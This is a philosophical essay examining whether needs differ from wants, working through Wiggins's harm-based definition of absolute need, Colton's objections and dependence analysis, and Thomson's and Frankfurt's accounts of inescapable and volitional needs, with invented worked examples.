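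A critic could try to combine the two by saying that a claim of need expresses a strong want of the speaker. On this view, the council wants the pensioner to eat vegetables and disguises its want as a fact about her, which would explain why the claim can conflict with her wishes. This may well be true of some officials, but it works badly as a general account. When a doctor says that a patient needs insulin, we check the claim by testing the patient's blood, and it would be just as true if the doctor hoped the patient would die. Minogue does not go as far as this critic. He says that nobody denies that a man without food will starve, and that he objects to how people formulate such facts.

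Flew avoids the inconsistency because he ties needs to wants without treating them as the same thing. His view is best understood as a safeguard that lets experts say what a person requires for her ends but not choose those ends for her. On this view, someone who makes the charge of imposition is objecting to people who misapply the concept of need, and assumes that some claims of need are correct, namely those that respect the person's own ends.

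### Misuse and participation

Defenders of needs can accept much of what Flew and Minogue say about abuse. In *Thinking About Human Need*, Doyal (1993) grants that "need" is among the first words that self-proclaimed authorities use to justify their power. Doyal was already a committed supporter of universal needs, having published *A Theory of Human Need* with Ian Gough two years earlier. He objects when critics go on to abandon universal needs altogether and say that each culture defines its own.

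A word can be misused and still refer to something real. Quack doctors have sold useless cures by telling people they were ill, but illnesses still exist. Flew himself reasons this way about "freedom". In his 1989 essay he complains that enemies of liberty describe compulsion as "positive freedom", but rather than suggest giving up the word, he tries to say exactly what freedom is so that readers can recognise the misuse. He insists that a prisoner who has no wish to leave his cell is no freer than one who longs to get out. If a person can be unfree without minding, it is not clear why he could not also lack something he needs without minding.

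Giving up the language of needs also carries political risks. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, Soper warns that people who do not care about the deprivation of others will seize on the argument that nobody may speak for the needs of others. Wants can be manipulated too, though Theology of Work doubts that advertisers can do this at will. It also doubts that we could ever define our wants independently of experts. The man with diabetes, for example, wants a particular insulin pump because a nurse told him about it.

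This still leaves the question of who decides. David Braybrooke, a Canadian philosopher, proposed in *Meeting Needs* (1987) that a community draw up a list of needs with a minimum standard of provision for each. He restricted the list to "course-of-life" needs, which people have throughout their lives or at certain stages, and left out adventitious needs, which, as Changing Minds' *Braybrooke Needs* explains, come and go with particular activities. Braybrooke also distinguished the population that makes the policy from the population whose needs it concerns. Flew's fears are more plausible when these are different people, as when a colonial administration decides what its subjects need, than when the people who settle the list also have to live with it.

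Doyal and Gough give further reasons for participation. They hold that the basic needs are physical health and autonomy, so officials who override people's choices damage one of the things they are supposed to protect. They also think good decisions require both the technical knowledge of professionals and people's knowledge of their own lives. A consultant can work out how much insulin the diabetic man should take, but the man may be the only one who knows that he skips his midday injection because the warehouse where he works has nowhere private to do it.

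These proposals reduce the danger but don't remove it. A majority can be wrong about what a disabled minority needs, and a person who loses the vote may still get the vegetable vouchers. Infants and people with advanced dementia can't take part, so someone has to judge for them on any theory, including Flew's. A community's budget will also limit what it can promise. The Pomona College notes suggest that Williams wrongly took the amount of medical need to be finite, and if it is unlimited, citizens will have to decide which needs to leave unmet.

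A vote can settle what a community will provide without making it true that anyone needs it, so letting citizens vote on their needs does not concede that needs are only preferences. Suppose that in 1900, before anyone had identified vitamins, a town had voted on a list of needs and left out vitamin C. Its members would still have got scurvy if they had eaten no fresh food. They could later have said that their list was mistaken, which would make little sense if it had merely recorded what they preferred at the time. A defender of preferences will answer that they wanted to be healthy all along, and would have voted for vitamin C had they known about it. That answer relies on informed preferences, and it leaves open whether the townspeople needed the vitamin because they would have wanted it, or the reverse.

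## Wiggins: needs whose end is fixed as the avoidance of harm

The Oxford philosopher David Wiggins holds that a person needs a thing, in the sense that matters most, if he cannot avoid harm without it. The definition does not mention what the person wants. Wiggins based it on facts like the one about the town that left vitamin C off its list, whose members would have had scurvy however they had voted and whatever they had preferred. He set out this account in "Claims of Need" (1985) and returned to it in *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2005).

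### The London motorways

Before he became an academic, Wiggins was a civil servant in the Colonial Office for a few years in the late 1950s. He later recalled, as quoted by Brandon, that "everyone knew in practice what need meant". Officials could tell a need from a mere desire, and a vital need from a lesser one, without a theory of either.

The distinction mattered more in the late 1960s, when London's council planned motorways from the suburbs to the centre. The legal philosopher Katsuhiko Ito (伊藤, 2013) describes the case in *還元不可能な概念としての「ニーズ」* ("Needs" as an irreducible concept), a study of Wiggins's work on need. The planners compared the present value of the time drivers would save with the cost of buying land and building the roads, and forecast a return of 20%. The roads would also have destroyed about 20,000 homes. Wiggins thought that the planners' method understated the effect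 on the people living in them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a road saves each driver ten minutes a day and that the planners value an hour at £1. Over 200 working days each driver gains about £33, which few people would call a vital interest. But 300,000 drivers gain £10 million a year between them. If twice as many people use the road, the benefit doubles and the case for moving the families who lose their homes becomes much stronger, even though nothing has changed for them.

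The sum counts a driver's wish to arrive sooner and a family's wish to stay where it lives as amounts of the same thing. If needs were only strong wants, the planners' only possible mistake would have been to underestimate how much the families wanted to stay, and a larger figure for compensation would correct it. Wiggins objected instead to the "total transformation of the lives" of some people to give a less important benefit to many more. To explain this objection, he had to say what a need is without measuring it by what people would pay.

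### From Anscombe and Aristotle to a definition

Wiggins started from Elizabeth Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). Anscombe says that when we claim an organism needs a certain environment, we mean that it will not flourish without that environment, not that we want it to have it. In this sense, a fern needs shade even if the gardener does not want it to grow.

Wiggins found an older source in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which defines the Greek word *anankaion*, meaning both "necessary" and "needed". Aristotle first applies it to things without which an animal cannot live, such as breathing and food. He then applies it to things without which some good cannot come about or some evil cannot be escaped. For example, a sick man must take medicine to cure his disease, and a merchant must sail to Aegina to get his money. According to Ito, Wiggins treats these two uses as forerunners of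 absolute and instrumental need. The match is imperfect because Aristotle groups medicine with the voyage to Aegina, whereas a definition based on harm would group it with food.

Wiggins chiefly took from Aristotle the link between needing something and its being necessary. He expresses this link with the schema "Necessarily, at time t, if such and such, then so and so". This means that in every way things could go from t onwards, if such and such holds, so and so holds too. For an instrumental need, the person's aim goes after "if". The merchant needs to sail to Aegina to get his money because he has sailed there in every future open to him in which he gets it.

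Wiggins defines absolute need by fixing its end as the avoidance of harm. The definition consists of three statements, each true if and only if the others are.

1. I need, in the absolute sense, to have x.
2. I need, in the instrumental sense, to have x if I am to avoid harm.
3. Things being as they actually are, it is necessary that if I avoid harm, I have x.

The man with type 1 diabetes therefore needs insulin because he has insulin in every future open to him in which he escapes harm. This was also true before his diagnosis.

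Wiggins considers only futures that match the actual world up to t and are realistically conceivable given the economy and technology of the time. If every logically possible future counted, a diabetic would not need insulin, since his pancreas could heal overnight. Wiggins also excludes futures that involve morally unacceptable acts. As Colton explains, this is why a person without shoes can need money to buy some even when he could easily steal a pair.

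The schema also separates three times that ordinary sentences can blur: when the need exists, when it must be met and when the harm would occur. Ito gives the example of someone who says that we need to close nuclear power stations within ten years to avoid harm fifty years from now. The speaker is attributing the need to the present. A need can therefore begin or end as circumstances change. A year before a friend's wedding, when a marriage was unlikely, Colton did not need to attend, but once the wedding was a week away, Colton did.

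Needs are also relative to a society, because what counts as harm varies. Wiggins quotes Adam Smith's remark that necessities include whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people to lack. He also gives the example of King Lear, who needed a retinue of a hundred knights after giving up his throne to his daughters, as his later treatment showed, though people don't need one simply as human beings. Needs are still not relative to wants. Lear's need depended on his situation, and he would have had it even if he had been too proud or too trusting to care about the knights.

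In *An Idea we Cannot do Without*, Wiggins allows the end after "if" to be any end that the person cannot forsake, not only the avoidance of harm. Ito points out that Wiggins sometimes calls such needs "quasi-categorical" and that his formulations vary from paper to paper, which suggests that he was never quite satisfied with them.

The new wording is ambiguous in a way that the old one was not. An end that a person cannot forsake might be one that remains part of his good whatever he thinks of it, such as health, or one that he cannot stop wanting, such as a gambler's end of winning back his losses. If the second kind counts, some absolute needs will depend on wants, though only on very persistent ones. The rest of the discussion uses the 1985 definition, which is clearer on this point.

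### Why "if" does not make the need conditional

Barry thought that a claim of need always depends on a further end, and Flew thought that every need is in some way hypothetical. Wiggins's definition may seem to prove them right, because it contains both an end and the word "if".

Wiggins replies that in the absolute sense "the purpose is already fixed" by what "need" means. If so, sentences about absolute needs are not elliptical. Someone who says "she kicked the door" has not left out "with her foot", because kicking is already something one does with a foot. Similarly, on Wiggins's view, someone who says that a child needs food has not left out "to avoid harm", since "[o]ne does not have to supply again what is already there." When a girl says she needs $200 for a dress, her father can agree that she needs $200 to buy it and still say that she doesn't need $200. He contradicts himself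 unless he is using "need" in two ways or, as Brandon would say, has two ends in mind.

A need is hypothetical in Kant's sense if it lapses when the person gives up a certain aim. But Wiggins's condition is "if I avoid harm", not "if I want to avoid harm". If the diabetic man falls into despair and stops caring what happens to him, he still needs insulin, because every future in which he avoids harm includes it.

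The diabetic man's need for insulin also does not depend on whether he actually avoids harm. "I need gloves if it is cold out" states a conditional need, so the speaker does not need gloves on a warm day. But if the man goes without insulin and dies, nobody would conclude from his failure to avoid harm that he did not need it. The clause "if he is to avoid harm" is part of the explanation of what it is to need something, and he has the need unconditionally.

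Wiggins gives good reasons for rejecting the chosen-end claim about absolute needs. His case against Barry is weaker, because Barry never said that the end had to be chosen. Barry could accept all three steps of the definition and add that the need gives others a reason to help because harm is worth preventing. Ito reports that Wiggins distinguishes the truth of a statement of need from its public or moral force. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, quotes Wiggins as expecting the absolute sense to be "normative or evaluative in virtue of its content". The two remarks are compatible, because calling something a harm evaluates it without settling who should prevent it or how much they should give up to do so.

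### Vital needs

Even if every absolute need is a need to avoid harm, some matter much more than others. Wiggins therefore describes needs by five features.

- The **gravity** of a need is how bad the harm would be if the person went without.
- Its **urgency** is how soon someone must act to prevent that harm.
- A need is **entrenched** if it is hard to alter. Ito explains this in terms of time. A need is more entrenched the less it matters which moment we consider, so that the need for oxygen, which lasts as long as the person lives, is more entrenched than the need for a course of tablets.
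- A need is **basic** if it is entrenched for a particular reason, namely that laws of nature, unalterable facts about the environment or facts about the human constitution rule out any future in which the person does without the thing and escapes harm.
- A need is **substitutable** if something else would do once we relax our standards a little. A patient who cannot swallow may need a glucose drip, but for most people bread would serve as well.

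Vital needs are those that are grave, entrenched and scarcely substitutable. Here is how three needs might compare.

| | A diabetic's insulin | An antibiotic for severe pneumonia | A villager's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Death without it | Possible death without it | Isolation, perhaps a lost job |
| Urgency | Days | Hours | Weeks |
| Entrenchment | Lifelong, unless medicine finds a cure | Ends when the infection clears | Ends if a bus route opens |
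| Basicness | Due to how his body works | Due to how infection affects the body | Due to where people built houses and shops |
| Substitutability | Only by another kind of insulin | Often by another antibiotic | By a bus, a taxi or deliveries |

The pneumonia patient's need is as grave as the diabetic man's and more urgent, but it will be over in two weeks. If entrenchment depends on how long a need lasts, hers is not entrenched, yet it would be absurd to deny on that ground that it is vital. One solution is to say that her vital need is the lifelong one for a body free of dangerous infection, which the antibiotic currently meets. Another is to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's broader description of an entrenched need as one that is inflexible to modification. Her need then counts as entrenched, however short it turns out to be, because nobody can alter it tonight.

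Many later writers have kept the general idea under other names. *Basic needs in normative contexts* finds that they mostly treat basic needs as a subclass of absolute needs, distinguished by how serious the harm is and by the kind of necessity that links the harm to going without. A person may suffer serious harm short of death, for example from lack of clothing or education.

Wiggins could now reply to the planners who said that London needed more motorways. If they meant "needed" in its absolute sense, they were saying that Londoners would come to harm in every realistic future without the roads. This is hard to believe. Wiggins argues that the lasting need is for access to places people often have to reach, rather than for mobility. A city can provide this access by putting shops and clinics closer to homes, so the need for a motorway is highly substitutable.

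Brandon objects that the planners probably meant that life could not go on much as before without the roads, not that Londoners could not get by without them. As with the official and the bus pass, he would have them state that aim openly. His reading of the planners seems fair, but it helps Wiggins in one respect. Once the planners admit that their aim is to keep life much as it was, they can no longer present the roads as something Londoners cannot do without.

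It is less clear that the typology gives the families what Wiggins wanted for them. Everyone has a vital need for shelter, but if the council offers a family a similar house two miles away, the need for this particular house looks substitutable too. The families would have to say that they would lose things a new house cannot replace, such as the neighbours who look after an elderly parent. This was probably true of many of them, but it has to be shown household by household, so Wiggins's definition is better at exposing weak claims of need than at establishing strong ones.

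### Colton's objections

Colton accepts that needing something roughly means requiring it to avoid harm, and credits Wiggins with the only detailed account of what "requiring" means here. But Colton thinks the account gives the wrong answer in several cases.

Suppose a bomb will explode tomorrow unless a woman turns a key by noon, and the key is too far away to reach. She needs to turn it. On Wiggins's account, this is true only if she turns the key in at least one conceivable future, even though she cannot get to it. But if we stretch what is conceivable that far, we should also allow a future in which the bomb malfunctions and she is unharmed without turning the key. It is then false that she turns the key in every future in which she is unharmed, so his account implies that she does not need to turn it. Wiggins could exclude the malfunction only by a rule that picks out what the key itself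 would change, and he does not give one.

Another difficulty is that Wiggins's definition makes people need whatever is bound to be true. Every animal born a thousand years from now, for example, will be identical to itself. This holds in every possible future, including every one in which the diabetic man avoids harm, so by the definition he needs it to be so. Colton is troubled less by the oddity of this result than by the flaw it reveals in the definition. If someone needs a thing, it should be better for him in some way to have it than not, and the definition does not guarantee this.

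Wiggins might exclude anything that holds in every future, whether or not the person suffers harm. This would deal with the animals, but similar cases would remain. In every realistic future in which the diabetic man stays well, he has small puncture marks where the insulin went in. In some futures in which he dies, he has none. So he would still need the marks, even though they contribute nothing to his survival.

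Colton also thinks that Wiggins recognises too few needs. If you wake up at sunset in a desert in shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night ahead, it seems equally right to say that you need a campfire, that you need warm clothes, or that you need a dune buggy to drive to safety. But any one of these could save you, so none of them is present in every future in which you escape harm. On Wiggins's account you therefore need only something very general, such as "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety".

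This objection is less damaging than the others. Wiggins can say that you have one need, to get through the night without freezing, and that the fire, the clothes and the buggy are possible ways to meet it. We say "I need a fire", but we also say "I don't need a fire, a coat would do", and Wiggins's account fits the second remark rather well. His strictness is an advantage for public policy, because on his account a council can't say that people need a motorway when trains would serve them equally well.

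Wiggins's definition ignores benefits that come before or after a harm and outweigh it. A man has a painful but worthwhile dentist appointment tomorrow. Under the definition, he needs something if there is some time at which he will be harmed unless he has it. Tomorrow is such a time, since he will be in pain then unless he skips the appointment. The definition therefore implies that he needs to skip it, although going would spare him months of toothache.

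Finally, people need to avoid dangers that may never harm them. Suppose a bomb has a 70% chance of exploding soon, and because atomic decay triggers it, nothing settles in advance whether it will go off. Anyone nearby needs to get away. But a person who stays has a 30% chance of being unharmed, so it isn't true that he avoids harm only by leaving. Similarly, most people who go without a seat belt on a given day come home safely, but they still needed one, and the same is true of vaccinations.

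Colton adds that Wiggins never says exactly what harm is. At times Wiggins seems to equate it with falling below a minimal level of flourishing. On that definition, a woman in severe pain would not need a drug that removed most of the pain but left her just below the minimum, since she would count as harmed either way. Defining harm as going without what one needs would make Wiggins's definition of need circular. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi use needs to explain harm and accept that they can then no longer explain needs by harm.

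### Need as dependence

Colton replaces Wiggins's question, "Do all the futures in which I am unharmed include this thing?", with a comparison. How would my life go with it, and how would it go without it? A person needs something to happen if and only if, were it not to happen, her life from now on would

- (i) for some stretch of time be unsatisfactory, and worse on average than if it happened, and
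- (ii) be worse in total than if it happened.

"Unsatisfactory" means below a threshold, which Colton allows to vary. To make the comparison, we keep the actual past until about the time of the event, then let things develop according to the laws of nature. The bomb with the distant key is in working order, so we ignore the imagined malfunction, and the bomb explodes if the woman does not turn the key. Animals are identical to themselves whatever happens, so nobody's life depends on their being so. In the desert you need the fire because you would freeze without it and nothing else is at hand.

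Both conditions are required. Someone with a headache coming on needs a painkiller, even if the rest of her life will be so good that an hour of pain hardly affects the average. Condition (i) allows for this because it applies to any stretch of time, however short. But an airline passenger who agrees to wait for a later flight in return for a large payment does not need to refuse the offer, although refusing would spare her a tedious afternoon. Condition (ii) explains why, since her life as a whole would be no better if she refused.

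Suppose we can score how well each day goes for the diabetic man from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 60 and an ordinary day at 70. One Monday he faces three questions, and the answer to each will affect only the next ten days. All the figures are invented.

| What he may need | If it happens | If it does not | (i) Below 60 and worse for a time? | (ii) Worse in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To replace his broken insulin pump | Ten days at 70, total 700 | Three days at 20, four at 50, three at 70, total 470 | Yes | Yes |
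| To get a new phone | Ten days at 74, total 740 | Ten days at 70, total 700 | No | Yes |
| To skip the dentist | Four days at 70, six at 50, total 580 | One day at 40, nine at 70, total 670 | Yes | No |

He needs the pump, because without it he would spend three days in hospital and four recovering, and nothing later would make up for them. He does not need the phone. It would improve every day, but his days are already satisfactory. He does not need to skip the dentist either, though skipping it would make Monday much more pleasant. He needs to go, because otherwise he would have six days of toothache at 50 and a lower total.

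Colton deals with chance by using expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose the man could stand near the bomb for no benefit, and death counts as 0 for each day he would have lived. Each of the next ten days then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 70 = 21. If he stays away, each day's expected score is 70. Whether or not the bomb goes off, he needs to stay away because his prospects depend on it. For a future event, Colton asks whether it is now highly probable that, when the time comes, the person's prospects will depend on it in this way.

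The answers depend on the threshold. If we raise it from 60 to 75, the man needs the new phone, since his days without it would be unsatisfactory and worse than his days with it. Wiggins mostly has a low threshold in mind, something like minimal flourishing. Colton puts it at a life that is going well, above one that is merely "okay" or "minimally decent", and points out that nobody thinks children need only what would make their lives just acceptable. The survey described in *Broad, subjective, relative* gives some evidence that other people agree. Laypeople were divided over whether basic needs are for avoiding harm, and they rated flourishing higher than avoiding serious harm as a mark of a basic need. But a higher threshold means that people need more things, which makes it less obvious that a need should take priority over a want.

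### Whether the repair separates needs from wants

Colton's analysis gives better answers than Wiggins's about the key, the dentist and the bomb. It also strengthens the case against the strong-want claim. In the example above, the man's need for a working pump depends on what would happen to him without it, and we did not have to ask how much he wants one. Colton's analysis also explains why having what we need is good for us, which would be a coincidence on Wiggins's definition.

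However, the repair makes the analysis less suited to Wiggins's original purpose. If a commuter's four hours of daily travel make her life unsatisfactory, and the council will build either a motorway or nothing, her life would be worse without the motorway, both for a time and in total. On Colton's analysis, she therefore needs it. Wiggins could have answered that better trains are a realistic alternative, so she needs only a quicker way to work. Because Colton considers what would happen without the road rather than what could happen, a council's refusal to consider trains can help to make its own road needed. Colton grants that Wiggins's limits on what is realistically conceivable suit needs that are meant to support political claims.

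Colton also classifies some needs that look absolute as needs that depend on goals. Suppose you drink one of two cups of water and then learn that one of them, nobody knows which, contained a deadly poison. You would say that you need an antidote. But if your cup was harmless, your life does not depend on getting one, and Colton concludes that you need it only because you have the goal of improving your odds. Many ordinary precautions are like this, since people take them without knowing whether there is any danger. Some needs for protection from harm do, then, depend on what the person wants.

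The larger difficulty is that the analysis relies on how good a life is for the person living it, and Colton deliberately leaves open what makes it good. It might be flourishing, pleasure or something else, such as the satisfaction of informed preferences. If it is the satisfaction of informed preferences, a man who understands his condition and prefers to die would gain nothing from insulin, and so would not need it. This result made the chosen-end claim look implausible, and Colton's two conditions do not rule it out. Wiggins's definition allows the same result, because he did not define harm.

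Whether the man needs to finish the marathon also depends on what makes a life go well. Suppose that if he fails to finish, he will be disappointed for weeks and nothing good will come of it. If a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants, those weeks might score 50 instead of 70, and he needs to finish the race just as he needs a working pump. If what matters is health and the ability to function, those weeks might still score 70, and he only wants to finish.

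## Thomson and Frankfurt: needs that cannot be chosen or given up

Neither Wiggins nor Colton says what makes a life go badly, so a critic can reply that harm consists only in not getting what one wants. The philosopher Garrett Thomson tried to fill this gap in his book *Needs* (1987) and the essay "Fundamental Needs" (2005) by basing harm on something behind a person's wants. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher known for his work on free will, had asked a slightly different question in 1984: which needs could a person get rid of by changing his mind? Their answers are similar, but they disagree about drug addicts.

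### Thomson's definition

Thomson calls a need fundamental if the thing needed is a non-derivative and inescapable necessary condition for avoiding serious harm. In *Deseos y Necesidades* ("Desires and Needs"), Thomson (1997) puts it more simply, saying that "A has a fundamental need for X" means that, so long as A lacks X, A necessarily suffers serious harm. Like Wiggins, he thinks the word "need" itself fixes the end of avoiding serious harm, so the claim is not elliptical.

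A need is derivative if the person has it only because of something else he is after, and non-derivative otherwise. Thomson imagines telling his friends that he needs $5,000 to buy a bracelet. They answer that he doesn't need the money, because he doesn't need the bracelet. He would miss their point if he insisted that the bracelet costs that much, or that he must have it for some further goal, such as impressing people at a party. To answer them, he would have to show that his life would go seriously wrong without the bracelet.

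A worker who tells his boss "I need a rest" is making a different sort of claim. Thomson thinks the worker would contradict himself if he added "but that's no reason to give me one". Barry would again find an unspoken premise, that the worker's health is worth protecting.

Derivative needs can be as urgent as fundamental ones. The diabetic man needs a prescription only because he needs insulin and the pharmacist won't supply it without one. If the law changed, he would no longer need the prescription, but as things stand he will die without it. It is also hard to say where derivation stops. A physiologist might say that he needs insulin only because his cells need glucose.

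A fundamental need is inescapable, in that a person must either have the thing needed or suffer serious harm. As McLeod explains the idea, a person may be able to leave such a need unmet but can't get rid of it. A hunger striker, for example, still needs the food he refuses. But someone who needs £900 for a skiing holiday can get rid of the need by staying at home.

Thomson allows that inescapable needs vary between cultures, and he does not assume that all humans share one nature. He thinks the usual debate about nature and society is irrelevant because we can't separate the two. Suppose a woman grew up in a village where everyone ate together, and eating alone in a city flat now makes her ill with loneliness. Her upbringing produced her need for company at meals, but she did not choose that need and can't now give it up.

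**Serious harm.** Thomson contrasts fundamental needs with luxuries, and uses "serious harm" for what happens to people who go without something indispensable, which they may not notice. A child who gets too little iodine may grow up less intelligent without ever feeling that anything is wrong, so the child's need for iodine is fundamental. A man who can't find his favourite coffee notices the lack at once but isn't seriously harmed by it.

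Thomson sets this threshold high. Colton reports that Thomson, in the 1987 book, excludes impairments from which a person would eventually recover without help. John's migraine will be gone by tomorrow, so on this test he has no fundamental need for a painkiller. Colton objects that people often need relief from pains that would pass on their own, which seems right. Someone in agony from a kidney stone needs morphine, even if the stone will soon pass and leave no damage.

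Thomson could answer that he is describing only a special class of needs. But he says that fundamental needs are the ones that give very good reasons for action, and it would be strange if relief from agony were not among them. His example of the worker is also a problem for him, since most people who say they need a rest would recover at the weekend. He would do better to count how bad a harm is while it lasts as well as whether it is permanent, and nothing else in his account prevents this.

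### The interests behind desires

Thomson recognises that if serious harm were just the frustration of desires, needs would only be what people require to satisfy their desires. He responds by adapting a question about holiness from Plato's *Euthyphro* to goodness: do we desire a thing because it is good, or is it good because we desire it? If a thing's only merit is that someone desires it, that person would have done just as well to desire something else. Thomson concludes that such a desire is trivial, and that a collection of trivial things doesn't add up to anything of vital importance.

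This argument is too quick. It may not matter which football club a boy decides to support, but after thirty years it can matter a great deal to him whether that club survives. Thomson's better argument concerns where desires come from.

Many people want status and work hard to get it. Thomson tentatively suggests that this desire expresses a need to belong. If it does, seeking status is a poor way to meet the need, because an ambitious person may work too much and neglect friends and family. Thomson calls the source of a desire an interest. The same interest in belonging might lead one person to want fame and another to want respectability, good clothes or victory over competitors. It would also explain how someone who has longed for success can later long to fit in, although the two desires seem to have little in common.

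An interest can produce a desire for the wrong thing. Thomson compares this to someone whose body needs salt but who craves sugar. Eating sugar satisfies the craving but leaves the person still short of salt.

Suppose a manager wants a promotion because, without realising it, she is lonely. If she gets the job, she will work until nine every evening and lose touch with her friends. If she is turned down, she will join a choir out of boredom and make several friends there. The rejection harms her and the promotion does not if harm is the frustration of desires, but the reverse is true if harm is damage to interests. The second conclusion is more convincing, although a defender of the desire account will point out that she presumably wants to keep her friends as well.

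Interests also vary from person to person, so Thomson can keep an attractive feature of theories based on desire. What is good for an adventurer may not be good for an artist or a priest. Because interests are general, a person can often do without the particular thing he strongly wants. Someone whose life lacks beauty needs more of it, but probably doesn't need one particular painting.

An interest in belonging differs from a desire, even a more general one, because desires usually depend on beliefs. If the manager stopped believing that the promotion was worth having, she would stop wanting it. Her interest in belonging does not depend on what she believes about belonging, and she didn't choose it. Thomson credits Freud with seeing that our deepest desires have a source we usually ignore, but criticises him for treating that source as an unconscious desire.

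In a review of *The Philosophy of Need*, which includes Thomson's later essay, Stan van Hooft (2007) illustrates the distinction with food. Everyone has an interest in food, but which food people desire depends on their circumstances. The distinction is easy to apply to food because a doctor can find that a patient is malnourished without asking what he wants to eat. It is harder to apply to belonging, because part of the evidence that the manager needs to belong is that she would be glad of company if she had it. Someone who reduces needs to wants can count that as a want she would have under better conditions.

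Flew's worry about experts also applies here. An official may say that a woman who wants a promotion really needs friends, and no blood test can show whether the official is right.

### Why nobody can be told to have different needs

A man who longs for revenge might be able to give up the longing, so it makes sense to ask whether he would be better off without it. According to Thomson, there is no point in asking whether he should stop needing water. He may regret being the kind of creature that needs it, but regret will not change the need. People deciding what to aim for can therefore question their desires but have to take their needs as given. Thomson writes in the 1987 book that needs can "provide a bedrock for evaluation" (quoted in McLeod).

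The argument relies on the principle that nobody is obliged to do what he cannot do. It shows that the diabetic man does nothing wrong by needing insulin, and that it would be foolish to tell him "you shouldn't need it", but not that the need is good for him. He would be better off with a working pancreas, and a scientist may reasonably spend her career trying to give him one.

Whether a need is inescapable also depends on the time span we consider. A short-sighted woman can't help needing glasses this afternoon, but an operation next year might end the need. If a person or society could remove a need over time, whether they should is a practical question again.

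Brandon raises the related objection that dwelling on inescapability and serious harm will either leave us with an official's bare minimum or lead us to treat particular ways of life as fixed when they are not. Thomson is unlikely to end up with the bare minimum, since his examples of needs include belonging and even discovering one's own dignity. The other danger is more serious. The men of a mining town may badly need the comradeship of the pit, and at sixty they may be unable to find it anywhere else. But that is no reason to keep the pit open for their grandchildren, who could form other attachments. Thomson could accept this if he treats each claim of need as a claim about particular people at a particular time.

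### Frankfurt's three kinds of need

As Szabat summarises it, Frankfurt's 1984 essay *Necessity and desire* starts from the idea that desires should be, and in fact are, subordinate to needs. Under Frankfurt's fairly modest principle of precedence, if one person needs a thing and another wants it without needing it, then, other things being equal, it is morally better for the first person to get it.

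The principle cannot hold for every need, because nearly every desire brings needs with it. Suppose two people hope to get the last seat on a train to Brighton. One says he wants to go to Brighton, and the other says she needs the seat to get there. Her need should not give her priority, since he also needs the seat to get there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Frankfurt therefore divides needs by how they relate to the person's will.

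- A **free volitional need** depends on a desire that the person could give up. For example, a collector needs one more stamp to complete a set.
- A **constrained volitional need** depends on a desire that the person cannot get rid of, such as an addict's desire for a drug.
- A **non-volitional need** does not depend on any desire. A sick person's need for medicine is an example.

Frankfurt argues that going without harms the person only if the need is constrained or non-volitional, and that only these needs have the moral force people usually associate with the word "need". A free volitional need has no more moral force than the desire behind it. The diabetic man's "I need to finish this marathon" expresses a free volitional need if he could give up his wish to prove something by running. If he has tried and can't, it starts to look like a constrained need.

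Colton points out that "desire" must have a narrow meaning if desires are to create volitional needs. He would like to be able to hold his breath underwater for five minutes, but he has not made this a goal, so he has no need to start training. The relevant desires are therefore closer to goals that a person has adopted.

Frankfurt understands harm as becoming worse off than one was, and he counts bad periods cumulatively. On this view, a man with constant back pain is harmed by the lack of a cure even if the pain never gets worse, because each day of pain adds to the total. Colton finds this account incomplete because it doesn't cover a drug that only partly improves a bad condition. But Frankfurt's account avoids the problem with Thomson's threshold, because it counts two days of agony as harm even if the patient then recovers.

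### The addict

A heroin addict's need for the drug depends on a desire, as the stamp collector's need does, but the addict cannot give up that desire at will. Frankfurt concludes that the addict's need therefore has the special force associated with needs. Thomson disagrees. According to van Hooft, Thomson holds that a need is not inescapable if it comes from a desire the person would be better off without, and he excludes the need for drugs on this ground.

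Thomson's test must be limited to needs that come from desires. The diabetic man would also be better off without his need for insulin, but he still has that need because it doesn't come from a desire.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the addict needs and when. He will be wretched if he gets nothing tonight, and he can't decide to stop craving by morning, though he may be free of the craving in a year. He can need something tonight without needing heroin, because a dose of methadone would do. Some of the harm of going without a drug also doesn't depend on the addict's desires. A heavy drinker who suddenly stops may have seizures and die, so he needs medical treatment even if he is unconscious or never wants to drink again. That need is non-volitional in Frankfurt's classification.

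On the craving itself, Thomson gives better advice about the addict's life as a whole, since the most useful thing anyone can do for him is to help him lose the desire. But Frankfurt better explains why a nurse should not treat his pleading like a request for a softer pillow.

Here is how the two accounts would probably classify some of the cases so far.

| | Frankfurt | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin for the diabetic man | Non-volitional | Fundamental |
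| $5,000 for a bracelet | Free volitional | Not fundamental, since it depends on a goal |
| Heroin for an addict | Constrained volitional | Not fundamental, since he would be better off without the desire |
| Morphine for a kidney stone that will pass | Non-volitional | Not fundamental, since he would recover anyway |
| A promotion for the lonely manager | Free volitional, unless she can't stop wanting it | Not fundamental, though her need to belong may be |

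Some desires that a person can't get rid of are, unlike the addict's, not needs. A man may be unable to stop wishing that he were taller, but if he shrugs and gets on with his day, he doesn't need to be taller. Frankfurt can say that the unmet wish does him no harm.

A jealous man who can't stop wanting to read his former wife's messages is a harder case for Frankfurt. He suffers when he can't read them, perhaps as badly as an addict in withdrawal, while she merely wants to keep them private. If his suffering makes this a constrained volitional need, the principle of precedence gives him an initial advantage over her. Frankfurt could reply that other things are not equal, because the messages are hers. That gets the right result, but it still treats access to the messages as something the man needs. It is more natural to say, with Thomson, that he needs to be rid of the obsession. But that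 requires judging what is good for him by something other than how much he wants a thing or how much he suffers without it.

### Ends that are not up to the person

Frankfurt accepts that needs depend on ends. In a passage that McLeod quotes, he writes that nothing is needed except as "an indispensable condition for the attainment of a certain end". McLeod therefore lists him with Barry and Flew among the instrumentalists.

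But a sick person's need for medicine is non-volitional, so he has it even if he has no desire to recover. Its end is his recovery, whether or not he has adopted that end. If an end does not have to be a purpose in anybody's mind, Frankfurt can hold the end-relativity claim while rejecting the chosen-end claim.

The addict did not choose to crave heroin, so his case refutes the narrower view that people's ends are always under their control. It is not enough to refute the wider chosen-end claim, because he does want heroin. The sick person who has no wish to recover is a counterexample to the wider claim too.

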